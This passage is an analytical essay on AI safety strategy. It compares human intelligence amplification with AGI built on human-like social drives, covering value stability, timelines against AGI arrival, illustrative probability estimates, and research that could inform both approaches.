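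The link is weaker if enhancement stops a step or two beyond the most capable people in history. With the earlier numbers for that case, the probability that both strategies fail is 0.26, compared with 0.23 if their failures were independent.

### Benson-Tilsen's case for amplification

Benson-Tilsen's argument for human intelligence amplification is mostly about ability. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he argues that if making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk from AGI, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent probably would. He also argues that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. It is much easier to build an AI that kills everyone than one that benefits everyone, so he expects extra intelligence to help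 most with the harder task.

Benson-Tilsen also hopes that enhancement would weaken the motive for building AGI, since millions of very capable people could cure diseases without it. A reader of *New cause area* (2026), his appeal for more funding, doubted this. The reader thinks developers are building AGI because they believe they can and expect it to be cheaper and more capable than any human. Benson-Tilsen has said he is quite uncertain whether enhancement would persuade developers to stop.

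His argument comes to depend on people's values when he considers who would use the new ability. He thinks societies stay safe largely because a strong moral majority restrains people who would do harm. If only a few people had access to enhancement, a harmful minority might capture it, or those few might become harmful themselves. He therefore wants it available to everyone, which would also make the majority better at restraining harmful people.

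Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend only modest enhancement, would choose candidates who are visibly altruistic. Benson-Tilsen considers restricted access mostly unworkable and ethically fraught, so in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he doesn't assume that only good people would be enhanced. His preferred method, germline engineering, would prevent selection for altruism anyway, because an embryo has no past behavior to judge. Open access is fairer, but it removes one safeguard that could keep enhanced people's values acceptable if their innate drives didn't. His plan therefore depends more on the shared claim than theirs does.

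### Why amplification might raise the risk

Benson-Tilsen also lists reasons why enhancement might make things worse. One is that it could make people better at developing dangerous technology without making them wiser about whether to develop it. He would like to increase wisdom and empathy too, but IQ is much easier to measure, so a real programme would mostly increase IQ.

He replies that wisdom and judgement are difficult mental tasks, and that even good values depend on understanding, so more brainpower should improve all of them. This argument is more convincing for judgement than for concern about others, since studies of ordinary people have found almost no relation between intelligence and compassion.

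One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* doubts that even judgement would improve much. The reader estimated that millions of people have IQs above 145, but said almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, and gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who isn't. The reader concluded that strategic competence may have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement could create harder problems without producing people better at choosing which problems to work on. This may be the strongest objection to his case, although some of those millions may have considered the arguments and disagreed, which isn't necessarily incompetence.

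Benson-Tilsen tentatively answered that enhancement would still be very valuable, but that good parenting and a healthy intellectual culture would be too. Another reader thought wisdom was easier to teach than other kinds of intelligence but probably harder to increase genetically, because nobody has a test for it and gathering enough data would take too long. In both answers, upbringing provides much of what supporters of enhancement might have expected to come from innate drives.

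Benson-Tilsen also worries that enhanced people would be outside the range that society knows how to guide. Adults might be less able to teach them values, find them suitable friends, or notice when they were lying or overconfident. Enhanced people might also decide that society was too badly run to deserve their cooperation. If enhancement were controversial, the parents who chose it might be unusually willing to break norms and might raise their children to do the same, and persecution could make those children antisocial.

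This worry also weakens his own argument about the best level of intelligence. Today's institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction might be harmful even if today's level isn't ideal in the long run.

A reader of *New cause area* made a similar point about upbringing, writing that children taught from birth that they are superior "don't sound immune to 'alignment problems' either". Another predicted that a country that adopted enhancement would look down on a neighbour that banned it and treat its people accordingly. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary so much that no clear line would separate them from everyone else, and that the technology should be cheap and widely available. That would help within a country, but it wouldn't stop another country from banning enhancement.

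He also worries about concentrated influence. The first large group of enhanced people might form a close community, make the same mistakes and stop pointing out one another's flaws. The public might trust the group too much and let it build an AGI that the group wrongly believed was safe. People who thought alike would be more like many copies of one machine, with no member to restrain the others.

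One reader suggested offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also agreed to a moral enhancement, such as greater empathy. If the moral enhancement changed their innate drives, they would have an edited set of drives, as a social-instinct AGI would, and their success would be better evidence about such an AGI. But somebody would have to decide what counted as a moral improvement, and a dictatorship might prefer obedience. Benson-Tilsen would oppose any work on a genetic score for obedience, but he admits that useful scores for other traits might correlate slightly with obedience.

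### Whether human motives come by default

Carlsmith is interested in enhancement for a different reason. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), he considers enhanced human labour, meaning work done by biologically enhanced or accurately emulated people, as a possible milestone on the way to safe superintelligence. It appeals mainly because these people would have human motives by default, while AI developers have to instil motives deliberately. He would therefore classify an emulation as AI if it were too inaccurate to preserve human motives.

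An enhanced person would start with human motives but might not keep them. Carlsmith notes that an emulation would also need to retain its human-like motives over time, and that an enhancement method becomes far less useful if it warps people's values too much. Giving an AI good motives may even be easier than emulating a person with good motives, because developers put much more deliberate effort into shaping what an AI wants.

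He also doubts that human motives are enough for safety. The usual argument that an AI would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, applies about as well to an agent with human motives. He thinks we feel safe around other people mainly because society limits what any one of them can do, not because people have a history of turning down realistic chances to take over. So he wouldn't assume that enhanced people with such chances were safe. He adds that people may be reasonably nice but aren't especially corrigible (willing to let others correct them or shut them down).

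In the example, enhanced people's chance of success is 0.30 higher than the machine's if the shared claim is true (0.8 − 0.5), but only 0.15 higher if it is false (0.2 − 0.05). Most of that 0.15 comes from laws, upbringing and other people, because by assumption the drives no longer keep values acceptable. Inheriting human motives is therefore an advantage, but much of it depends on the shared claim. The advantage depends less on the claim if enhancement is modest and other people can still say no.

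### Whether enhancement could arrive in time

Even if enhanced people kept excellent values, they could only help if they grew up before somebody built a dangerous AGI. These are three estimates of when the first strongly enhanced adults could be working, counted from 2026:

| Who made the estimate | Developing the technology | Growing up | First working adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen, if well funded | 5–10 years | 15–20 years | 2046–2056 |
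| Millidge | 15–30 years | At least 20 years | 2061–2076 |
| A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* | About 50 years in all | Included | About 2076 |

Benson-Tilsen's estimate assumes $200 million to $1 billion in funding, and he expects slow adoption and regulatory obstacles at first. The reader's estimate, which the reader calls a wild guess, is longer because it assumes that one lightly modified generation would have to grow up safely before anyone tried a larger change. Actual funding is much smaller than Benson-Tilsen assumes. According to *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026), the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2–4 million to human enhancement and empowerment in 2026, at most 2% of his lowest figure.

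AGI may well arrive sooner. In an *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen acknowledges a very common objection to his work, that AGI seems very likely to come within a decade or two. Millidge considers even ten years a long wait. The reader who expects enhancement to take about 50 years expects AGI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that. At the long end of both ranges, superintelligence would arrive in about 2056, just late enough for one generation of enhanced children to grow up on Benson-Tilsen's schedule.

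In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares, who support enhancement, write that it isn't a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032 and can't run alongside an AI race. They would halt AI development first. Benson-Tilsen, another supporter, also puts a halt first, but he doesn't think anyone should be more than 80% confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years.

He estimates that having a way out of the danger in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. For example, if there is a 5% chance that the first dangerous AGI would arrive during those ten years, and enhanced people would prevent a catastrophe one time in five, then speeding up enhancement would reduce the risk by one percentage point (0.05 × 0.2). That is a large benefit for a fairly cheap programme, but it doesn't help in the other 95% of cases.

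The link hardly matters if enhanced people are unlikely to arrive in time. If their chance of doing so is only one in ten, and arriving late counts as failure, the probability that both strategies fail is 0.70, compared with 0.69 if they were independent. The advice in the first table also reverses, because copying the drives more accurately would raise the chance of success by about 0.046, while better institutions for enhanced people would raise it by only 0.005. So if AGI is likely to come soon, its designers have good reason to work on the drives even though the shared claim may be false.

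Evidence from enhanced people would almost certainly come too late for those designers unless governments halted AI development for decades. Enhanced children might show early signs of kindness or cruelty, but what they would do with real power as adults matters more. Enhancing adults would give faster results, but the gains from gene editing would probably be too small, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't know of any other fast method that seems likely to work.

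Evidence from machines could arrive much sooner than evidence from enhanced people because, as Millidge has pointed out, developers can train, copy and reset small agents in ways that nobody can with people. For the next two decades, supporters of enhancement will probably learn more from experiments on machines than AGI designers will learn from enhanced people.

### Research that helps both strategies

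A detailed map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would help both designers of a social-instinct AGI, who need to know which circuits to copy, and supporters of enhancement, who need to know which circuits to protect. The hypothalamus is only about 4 cubic centimetres, roughly 0.3% of the human brain, so mapping it would be a far smaller project than mapping the whole brain. It would still be very ambitious, because the human hypothalamus has many millions of neurons. The adult fruit fly brain, for which an international team published a complete wiring diagram in 2024, has about 140,000.

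Researchers would need to record and alter the activity of matching cells in animals as well as have a wiring diagram, because the diagram doesn't show what the circuits do or how strongly each one affects behaviour. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers three ways to give an AGI concepts of human emotion that its reward function could use. The AGI could have similar emotions itself, programmers could find the concepts inside a trained system and label them, or they could build the concepts by hand. He thinks all three would benefit from a complete working model of human emotions and moods. Nobody has such a model, and he doesn't know how to get one soon.

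Another useful project would be testing whether personalities differ partly because innate drives differ in strength. Byrnes needs to know how strong Sympathy Reward can be before it overrides everything else, and ordinary people may already vary widely in its strength. Psychologists could test his prediction about eye contact and the wish to be liked without new brain technology.

The same data could test the shared claim within the human range. Researchers could measure the strength of people's social drives, their intelligence and how kindly they behave, then fit this equation:

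kindness = a + b × drive + c × intelligence + d × drive × intelligence

If intelligence is measured in standard deviations from the mean, b is the effect of the drive in someone of average intelligence, and d is the change in that effect for each standard deviation above average. With made-up values of b = 0.4 and d = −0.05, the effect would fall to 0.3 in someone two standard deviations above average, a drop that could easily go undetected in a small study. If the trend continued, the effect would be only 0.05 at seven standard deviations, Benson-Tilsen's target. A value of d close to zero would be encouraging, though it wouldn't show what happens at higher levels of intelligence than those studied.

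The hard part would be measuring a drive separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Physical reactions to a face or to another person's pain might help, but they also depend on what people have learned. If researchers could solve this, they might find gene variants that affect the drives. Anyone selecting embryos for intelligence could then avoid disturbing those drives. A government that wanted compliant citizens could misuse the same knowledge.

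Brain research could also bring AGI closer. Benson-Tilsen warns that neuroscience is more likely to help people build a working mind than a safe one. The danger probably depends on which part of the brain researchers study. He wants research on why children's brains learn so well and what limits adult brains. The answers could help someone design an implant, but they would also be the most useful findings for a developer of brain-like AGI. Genetic selection is safer in this respect, because scientists can choose variants associated with higher intelligence without understanding what those variants do.

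Brain emulation is the riskiest case. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen warns that partial success could be a major advance towards AGI, and says he would not recommend funding it unless he changed his mind about its safety. Byrnes is more in favour of the brain scanning that emulation requires, but he wants it to come before brain-like AGI. In the scenario he is planning for, developers who still lacked brain scans would have a couple of years at best to invent the technology and get an emulation running.

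Research on the steering subsystem should be less dangerous if Byrnes is right that social drives don't make an AGI more capable. But Jilk and colleagues thought social drives might be essential to human-level cognition, in which case understanding them could help developers build an AGI sooner. Until someone settles that disagreement, behavioural studies of personality and experiments on small artificial agents are safer places to start than detailed maps of the brain, and researchers can do both without waiting for children to grow up.
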